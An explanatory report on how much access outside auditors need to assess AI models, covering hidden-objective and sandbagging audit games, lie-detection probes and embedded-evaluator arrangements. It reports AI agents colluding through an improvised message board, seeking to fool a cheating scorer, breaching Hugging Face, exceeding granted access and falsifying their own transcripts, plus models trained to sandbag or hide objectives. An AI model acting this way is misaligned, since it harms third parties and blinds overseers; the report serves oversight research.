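If a regulator gives a developer duties that the developer can't pass on, someone has to check whether they are met. Researchers and auditors disagree about how much access an outsider needs to do that. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't do a rigorous audit if they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Their paper uses existing research, without new experiments, to explain what each kind of access makes possible. Later researchers have tried to measure how much difference access makes.

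### What each kind of access makes possible

A general-purpose model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. An auditor with black-box access has to guess which ones matter, and can easily miss a failure that only a strange input triggers. Testing can therefore prove that a fault exists but can't rule faults out. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

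Output probabilities, a form of grey-box access, help auditors decide what to try next. Suppose an auditor is looking for a prompt that gets a model to answer a forbidden question. With only black-box access, every failed attempt looks much the same because the model refuses each time. With probabilities, the auditor can see that one wording made the forbidden answer slightly more likely and try similar wordings.

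With white-box access, an auditor can calculate the *gradient*, which shows how small changes to the input would change the output, and use it to choose the changes most likely to make an attack work. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as inefficient versions of this method. Gradient methods can also produce prompts that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to write.

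An auditor who can read a model's activations can look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the answers the model gives to conservatives and liberals. With the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be tailoring its answers. If it succeeds, that doesn't show the model is tailoring them, since a model could register a user's politics without acting on them.

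An auditor can fine-tune a model to look for hidden abilities without having a copy of its weights. The developer can run the auditor's training on its own machines, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access".

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. An auditor who learns that the people who rated a model's answers during training were not representative knows which biases to test for first. Seeing the developer's own test results lets an auditor spend time on other tests. Training data can also be worth searching directly. Researchers who examined widely used open datasets found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

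According to the paper, researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing an attack on an open-weight model and then using it on the closed one. An outsider can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box methods without access to the audited model's weights, which weakens the case for demanding them.

### When outputs are enough

Cathy O'Neil audits algorithms for companies and regulators. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), her reply to the paper, she argues that auditors should determine whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find out why. If an algorithm treats Black patients badly, the audit is complete once the auditor has shown this. An auditor who was also paid to repair faults would have an incentive to report the ones they could fix.

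O'Neil also denies that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated real people. If the system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't care how it reasons, though she accepts that one test is not enough.

O'Neil mostly wants to know whether a system already in use has harmed some group, which its past decisions can show. Casper and colleagues also want to know the worst a model could do, including with inputs nobody has tried. An unreleased model has no past decisions to examine, and historical data doesn't cover attacks that haven't happened yet.

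Casper and colleagues use "black-box" differently from O'Neil. Under their definitions, a company's records of how it has used a system count as outside-the-box access. O'Neil gets such records from cooperative companies or through regulators who require them. An outsider with only API access could not do the same audit.

An experiment on medical prediction models supports O'Neil's view for relatively simple systems. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial. Each predicted either death or "death or dependency" from 25 facts about a patient. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and in others the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age.

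GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but it could not see the weights, and the prompt did not mention planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs on the flawed models (96 percent). A short program that Liu and Yang wrote to check for the three kinds of flaw found the flaw in all 24 flawed models, so the task did not require an especially capable auditor.

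Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two unflawed neural networks. This hardly improved its descriptions of how those networks made predictions, which accounted for 95.1 percent of the variation in the predictions, compared with 94.7 percent from queries alone. This part of the experiment did not test whether weights help an auditor find flaws.

Astra also raised many false or trivial alarms. The researchers could check 1,089 of its reports, and 60 percent of those failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15 percent of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. An auditor would have to verify each report before accusing a company. A language model is also much harder to cover with queries than a model that takes 25 facts and returns one number.

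Even for bias, a black-box test can miss what a better one would find. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model's internals to look for bias. The method often indicated substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test had found little. The researchers then confirmed the risk by changing the inputs in a different way, which needs only black-box access, so the evidence was available in the outputs. This fits O'Neil's advice to use several tests, but it also suggests that examining a model's internals can help an auditor choose which tests to use.

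### A model with a hidden objective

Discrimination often leaves a pattern in a system's decisions, but a model that conceals its purpose is harder to audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had four teams investigate a model without telling them what was wrong with it.

The hidden objective involved a *reward model*, a separate model that scores answers during post-training. Reward models can have biases, such as a preference for a certain format, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases and trained their model on documents that described these biases as real discoveries. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit all but five of the biases and to hide what it was doing.

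The five omitted biases served as a test. If the model exploited those too, despite having only seen them described, it must have learned a general goal of scoring well with the reward model, not just a list of habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, discovered the objective. The team that failed had only API access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this as evidence that access matters.

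The evidence is suggestive but limited. Only one team worked through an API, and with four teams it's hard to separate the effect of access from differences in background and skill. The training data also made the biases unusually easy to find because it described them in plain words. An auditor who searched a real developer's data would seldom find a written account of the model's fault. Because teams received the weights and data together, the game does not show which of them a team needed.

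*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it. The rebuilt model also learned to exploit the five biases left out of its training. The paper did not repeat the game with teams of auditors.

The replication shows how much a black-box result can depend on the model. In the original study, Marks and colleagues prompted the model to continue a description of "the assistant" in the third person instead of answering as the assistant. In 11.4 percent of attempts, this revealed information about the biases. At that rate, an auditor making 20 independent attempts would have about a 91 percent chance of getting at least one revealing answer. In the replication, the same technique almost never worked after the model had been trained in concealment.

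The researchers then looked inside the rebuilt model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents describing the biases. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditing team to the answer.

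### More models and more tools

People can't play the game twice because they already know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes one solution, using AI agents as auditors. Researchers can then run the same audit many times with different tools.

AuditBench applies this idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to train the behaviour into the model and two to stop the model from admitting it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

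With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without using the model's internals. In that tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued each one as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. All three count as black-box, but they require more control over the input than an ordinary chat window gives.

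One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the auditing agent discover this. A black-box tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, and some of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

White-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the group of models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger concealment training. A tool meant to make models more honest reduced success to 22.3 percent overall, because models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. In other cases, a tool produced a useful clue but the agent failed to interpret it. A more capable agent might do better, so these results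 don't show that a model's internals contain little useful information.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the developer trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group best resembles a future model with a real hidden fault, so an auditor can't assume that a tool that worked on one model will work on the next.

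### Models that hide what they can do

Some audits measure abilities, such as how well a model can hack. A model might *sandbag*, or deliberately score below its real ability, and a developer that trusted the score might release the model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did.

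The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations, but they could not train them. They classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and were confident that only one model was fit for release, but that model was sandbagging. Their measurements of activations gave better clues than the models' answers, but the auditors didn't trust those measurements enough to rely on them.

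The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, this time with permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but became less sure about the other. They finished with two of five correct, about as good as random guessing.

Training was much more useful for bringing out hidden abilities than for proving that a model had hidden them. Training on a single correct example from a test restored both sandbagging models to full performance on that test. But training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model can hack may not need that proof, since they can judge its ability from the restored score.

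The auditors might have done better with more time. They never trained any model on an example from the hacking test, where the second sandbagging model was underperforming, and later analysis suggested that doing so would probably have exposed it. The contest also involved only one auditing team, and the other team had deliberately trained its models to deceive. A model that began to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch, though one that resisted further training might be harder.

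Auditors could do this kind of training through an API, without receiving the weights. OpenAI's decision to wind down self-serve fine-tuning makes this harder for auditors who have no agreement with the company.

Whether a model hides its misbehavior makes a large difference to whether auditors catch it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless models. The study tested Anthropic's own auditing methods, so it doesn't establish how well an outsider with less access would do.

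### Trading access for queries and computing power

Most of these experiments varied what the auditor could see. But auditors are also short of data and computing power. Developers may provide these more readily than access to model internals, which they guard partly to protect trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested how far one resource can replace another.

They had no human auditors. For each audit task, they trained a *probe*, a small neural network that receives some information about a model and tries to answer the audit question. They varied three things:

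- access, from the model's outputs alone to the activity in its *hidden layers*, the stages of calculation between input and output
- data, meaning the number of queries or recorded conversations
- computing power, measured by the size of the probe

The researchers compared probes trained with many combinations of these resources. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could make up for limited access with more queries. They ran the experiment 64 times for each combination, varying the random choices.

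**Fairness.** In the first task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a lender's model approves 60 percent of applicants in one group and 45 percent in the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data to produce gaps of different sizes. When the probe was reasonably large, using more queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

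An auditor can measure the gap in approval rates between two groups without weights or training data because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. The auditor's main problem is having too few outputs. If a model approves about half of each group, directly comparing 50 applicants from each gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each, the standard error falls to one point.

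The second task tested whether an auditor could detect a company manipulating its model's answers. When the auditor asked about one case, the company might return the model's answer to a similar case that had the opposite result. A lender could do this to hide a pattern of unfair rejections.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

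Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. Either decision could be genuine, so there was nothing to detect. Access to the raw score behind each decision added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains more information about the case the model really received.

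Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so even an auditor who sees all the hidden layers may miss much of the cheating. Using more queries helped, up to about 100 per model. The task also assumes that the company passes on the model's real internal activity for the case it substituted. Goyal and colleagues think that faking many layers would be harder than faking one decision, but they did not test a company that tried to fake the layers.

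**Lies by language models.** The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. In the main test, each model had to say whether a statement was true, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was under instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

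The average AUROC scores show the combined effect of extra conversations and access to internals. Goyal and colleagues report that, without access to internals, extra conversations raised the score by about 0.17. The first figure in the table is calculated from that gain.

| Recorded conversations | Without hidden layers | With one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

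Access to one hidden layer helped slightly more than 2,900 extra conversations did. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 conversations.

The scores behind these averages varied by model. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access raised the Mistral score by 0.21, and more conversations could make up for a lack of access to its hidden layers. A rule that set one level of access for every model might therefore give auditors more access than they need for some models and too little for others.

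A probe with a high AUROC can still give an auditor many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of lies and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest replies. Among 1,000 replies that include ten lies, it would flag nine lies and 99 honest replies.

### New kinds of lie

An auditor usually doesn't know in advance how a model might deceive people. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on lies unlike those the probes were trained on. In the first set, a model claimed not to know the answer to a question when the person asking had stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it chose a different answer under similar pressure. In the third, a model made false claims about itself.

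With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. Probes with 3,000 conversations scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral on lies in which a model changed its answer under pressure, about the same as guessing.

When a probe had access to hidden layers, extra conversations lowered its average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes were learning features of one kind of lie. The hidden layers may also have revealed that the model had instructions to deceive, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions instead of the lie.

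This seriously limits the use of such probes in real audits. The researchers also had thousands of replies already labelled as honest or false, which an outside auditor would have to collect or create. Auditors may be able to do this for a known problem, but a high score on that problem is weak evidence that they would catch a new one.

The experiments still give a regulator some guidance on what to do when a company offers more queries in place of access to internals. The offer may be a good one for an auditor measuring a fairness gap, but it would be a bad one for an auditor who suspects the company of returning false answers, since no number of yes-or-no decisions helped in that test. Both results come from very small models with five inputs, so the exact figures are a poor guide to what an audit of a leading system would need.

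### Matching access to the question

Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights or training data, and the successful teams in the game run by Marks and colleagues had both. Casper and colleagues argue convincingly that auditors need data to trace a fault to its source, and documents to judge whether a developer acted responsibly. But none of these experiments measured how often auditors with either kind of outside-the-box access find a problem that others miss.

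The table lists the least access with which researchers have answered each question in a test, or come closest to answering it.

| Audit question | Least access shown to help | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model's average prediction differ between two groups? | Outputs, with enough queries (Goyal and colleagues) | A poorly chosen test of a language model can miss bias |
| Does a simple medical prediction model have a serious flaw? | Queries alone (Liu and Yang) | Many reports were false or trivial, and the method may not suit language models |
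| Will a model break the rules of a simulated task? | Queries to an unreleased version with its filters off (AISI's test of Astra) | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Does a language model have a concealed bad habit? | Queries, with control over the text format; 58 percent success at best (Sheshadri and colleagues) | **Partial gap:** no tool helped much on the hardest models |
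| Does a model have a hidden general objective? | Weights and training data together (Marks and colleagues) | One game with four teams, which did not separate weights from data |
| Can a model do more than its test scores suggest? | Permission to fine-tune it (Taylor and colleagues) | Only two sandbagging models, both artificial |
| Is a model deliberately underperforming? | **Gap:** no level of access gave reliable results | Training also improved some honest models |
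| Did the company return the model's real answer? | Raw scores help a little and hidden layers help more (Goyal and colleagues) | Small artificial models, and no attempt to fake internal activity |
| Is a reply a familiar kind of lie? | Reply text with thousands of labelled examples; one hidden layer improves the result (Goyal and colleagues) | Results vary between models |
| Is a reply a new kind of lie? | **Gap:** even full access to hidden layers averaged only 0.67 | Extra data or access sometimes made detection worse |
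| Did someone plant false information in the training data? | **Gap:** none of these experiments tested it | Access to the data makes a search possible, but its success rate is unknown |
| Did the developer follow its own safety procedures? | **Gap:** none of these experiments tested it | Auditors would need records and staff accounts, which may be incomplete or false |

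## Who decides what outside assessors may see and publish

Anyone can test a public chatbot or download an open-weight model. But an outside assessor usually needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, the internals of a closed one or a company's records. The access the developer grants limits which questions the assessor can answer, and their contract may limit what the public learns.

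### What developers usually allow

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that developers often gave outside assessors only black-box access, limited information that the assessors frequently couldn't verify, and days instead of weeks to do their work. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

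Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make such arrangements easier to compare.

| Access level | Access to the model | Information about it | When this might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk of large-scale harm |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

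An assessor with more time can also design tests for the particular model, find mistakes in them and run them again.

The levels describe access but don't require any developer to give it. In them, access to a model and information about it increase together, which isn't always true in practice. After the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, outside investigators received more than a thousand transcripts of what the AI agents had done, but they could not send the main model any questions.

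### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the targets could not be broken into through the specified flaw.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through the same internal service, Artifactory. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create directories there and used a directory's name to ask for help. Other agents found the message and replied in the same way. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000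 messages and files through this improvised message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, although OpenAI was not running that check.

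On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal unrelated data, and that afternoon another agent ran its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Many stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

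### Six days at OpenAI's offices

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. On July 28, METR published its view of which questions outside investigators should try to answer after such an incident. According to The Decoder, the central ones were what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

The next day, METR and Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI that covered only part of this. It listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how good OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation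 and planned repairs were.

These were large omissions. The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the investigation covered only June 26 to July 13. OpenAI could set these limits because it had invited the investigators. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not even trigger California's duty to report serious AI incidents.

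The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received about 200 more and 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were file fragments. The full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the investigators back for two days in early August. They estimated that their transcripts held only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30 percent. For a third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search that the investigators could check. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded from this that they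 had a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity.

The investigators learned only on the third visit, from the extra data, that some agents had successfully falsified their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. A report based on the two days originally planned would have missed this. They found it in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though every case they saw was a small and obvious test.

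Fortune (2026) asks why OpenAI failed to preserve about 10 percent of the agents' logs. Wijk and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to resets of the isolated environments where the agents ran. They saw no sign that OpenAI had removed anything from the transcripts it gave them.

The outside assessors could not question the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant that no outsider could rerun the exercise with different instructions to see whether the attack would still happen.

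The three investigators had far too much text to read in six days. They used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack had been Sol. Sol often wrote its summaries from the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

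### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, to protect its intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

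The published report marks these redactions and states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they say they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

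This admission is to their credit, and it shows that a developer can influence a report without rejecting any of its findings. METR and Redwood took no fee, but they needed OpenAI's permission to do the work and would need it again next time.

Even so, the investigation was a useful study of how the agents behaved. In July, The Decoder had summarised OpenAI's account as agents breaking into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a benchmark. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Better protection for the answers would therefore not have removed the main motive. The investigators also showed how the impossible tasks and the shared software service contributed to the incident, and found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident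 Technical Report* acknowledges that the investigators' assessment informed its analysis. However, the terms of the investigation prevented it from being an audit of OpenAI.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside assessors have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

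On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted them to verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. That same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor. An evaluator can only report and recommend, so its influence depends heavily on what it can publish.

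Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

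More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have signed an open letter from evaluators that proposes minimum conditions for their work. Under these conditions, evaluators would control their findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. Embedded evaluators would also have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition that Accenture doesn't meet.

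Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it sells services built around Claude, and a damaging report on Claude's safety would make those services harder to sell.

### The dispute over publication

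Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that reports or departing evaluators could reveal trade secrets. A contract that Reuters saw could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

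Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators until it had a working relationship with them. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

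Some of the disagreement is about what counts as control. A company whose approval is needed only for confidential details may still block an important finding if the evidence for it is confidential. Reuters' sources said such cases had already led to arguments and redactions.

While OpenAI was finalising contracts with assessors, it dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The public accounts do not establish what the employees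 shared or whether the dismissals were justified. Either way, if staff believe that talking to evaluators could get them dismissed, they will tell evaluators less.

### The terms since October

On October 15, Anthropic announced that METR had started work inside the company. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

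On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess, among other things, whether OpenAI's training gave models a reason to undermine their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect it if they did.

| Arrangement | What the assessor can examine | Who controls publication |
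|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Transcripts, message-board records and staff accounts bearing on seven questions | OpenAI could redact anything not public; the report could describe its scope and terms |
| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio, which works on biosecurity) | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | The evaluator needs no approval; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can publicly challenge |
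| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | Nearly what an employee can, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Similar to the second tier |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, and conversations with researchers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

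Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake but limits the use of staff accounts, which may be the only evidence that a company ignored its own procedures.

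The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives assessors "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. This is less than employee-level access because OpenAI still helps decide what is needed. An evaluator who can look around freely may find a problem that nobody thought to include in the assessment.

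METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows how much a developer's terms can change within weeks. In September, METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit the text before publication, but METR approved the final version. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on October 20 and November 5. The value of the new arrangement will be easier to judge once METR publishes something Anthropic did not want published.

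### Why developers set limits

Charnock and colleagues accept that giving assessors access puts a developer's trade secrets at risk. An assessor who sees output probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's design, including its size. Someone who assesses several companies could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Ordinary customers pose some of the same risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research that used only API access to infer a model's characteristics or train another model to copy its behaviour.

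**Security.** A dishonest assessor could misuse a version of a model that has no safeguards, and thieves could attack an honest assessor to steal a developer's weights or security plans. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a small organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

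Records of real conversations may include details of customers' medical or legal problems. Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR. An evaluator inside Anthropic may therefore learn a great deal about how the company trains Claude but much less about what happens to the people who use it.

Outside assessment takes staff time because someone has to collect the data, answer questions and supervise access. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers while the company was still running its own investigation. In early August, OpenAI told them that reconstructing all the data they wanted would take substantial additional time, but it supplied most of the data within two weeks.

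These reasons justify some limits better than others. Few safety questions depend on a model's exact architecture, and Anthropic says it will generally try to share even that when it matters enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. A developer's training methods are also trade secrets, but nobody can explain how a model developed an unwanted behavior without knowing them.

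### Whether the remedies work

Having assessors work at the developer's offices, on its computers, reduces the risk of leaks and makes large investigations possible. OpenAI raised the Hugging Face investigators' usage limit for its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which let them analyse the transcripts in the time they had. But working on site also makes it easier for the company to monitor its assessors. One measure under discussion in October would have had employees watch embedded evaluators at work. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews instead, since an employee is unlikely to criticise a safety decision in front of a colleague.

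Another proposal would bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. Because so few organisations are qualified, this could leave some developers without an experienced evaluator. Anthropic's arrangement with METR uses a less restrictive precaution. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work.

The simplest way to provide secure remote access to a model's internals is a special API that accepts approved kinds of analysis and returns the results. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer where an assessor's program can run on a developer's data while each side keeps its own material private. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. Charnock and colleagues think the last two methods must become more efficient and easier to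 run before developers can rely on them at scale. MINT Research describes a pilot audit by AVERI as one way to give auditors secure access to non-public information.

Most work on secure access has focused on protecting developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, because otherwise people can't fully trust their independence or results. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers wrote part of their first draft at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI then sent it to the researchers' own accounts.

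Secure technology cannot ensure that a developer supplies the right data, though. If OpenAI had put only its first selection of transcripts into an enclave, the investigators would have seen only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, despite the excellent security. They solved the selection problem by asking for a simple search rule and checking the results against a random sample of messages.

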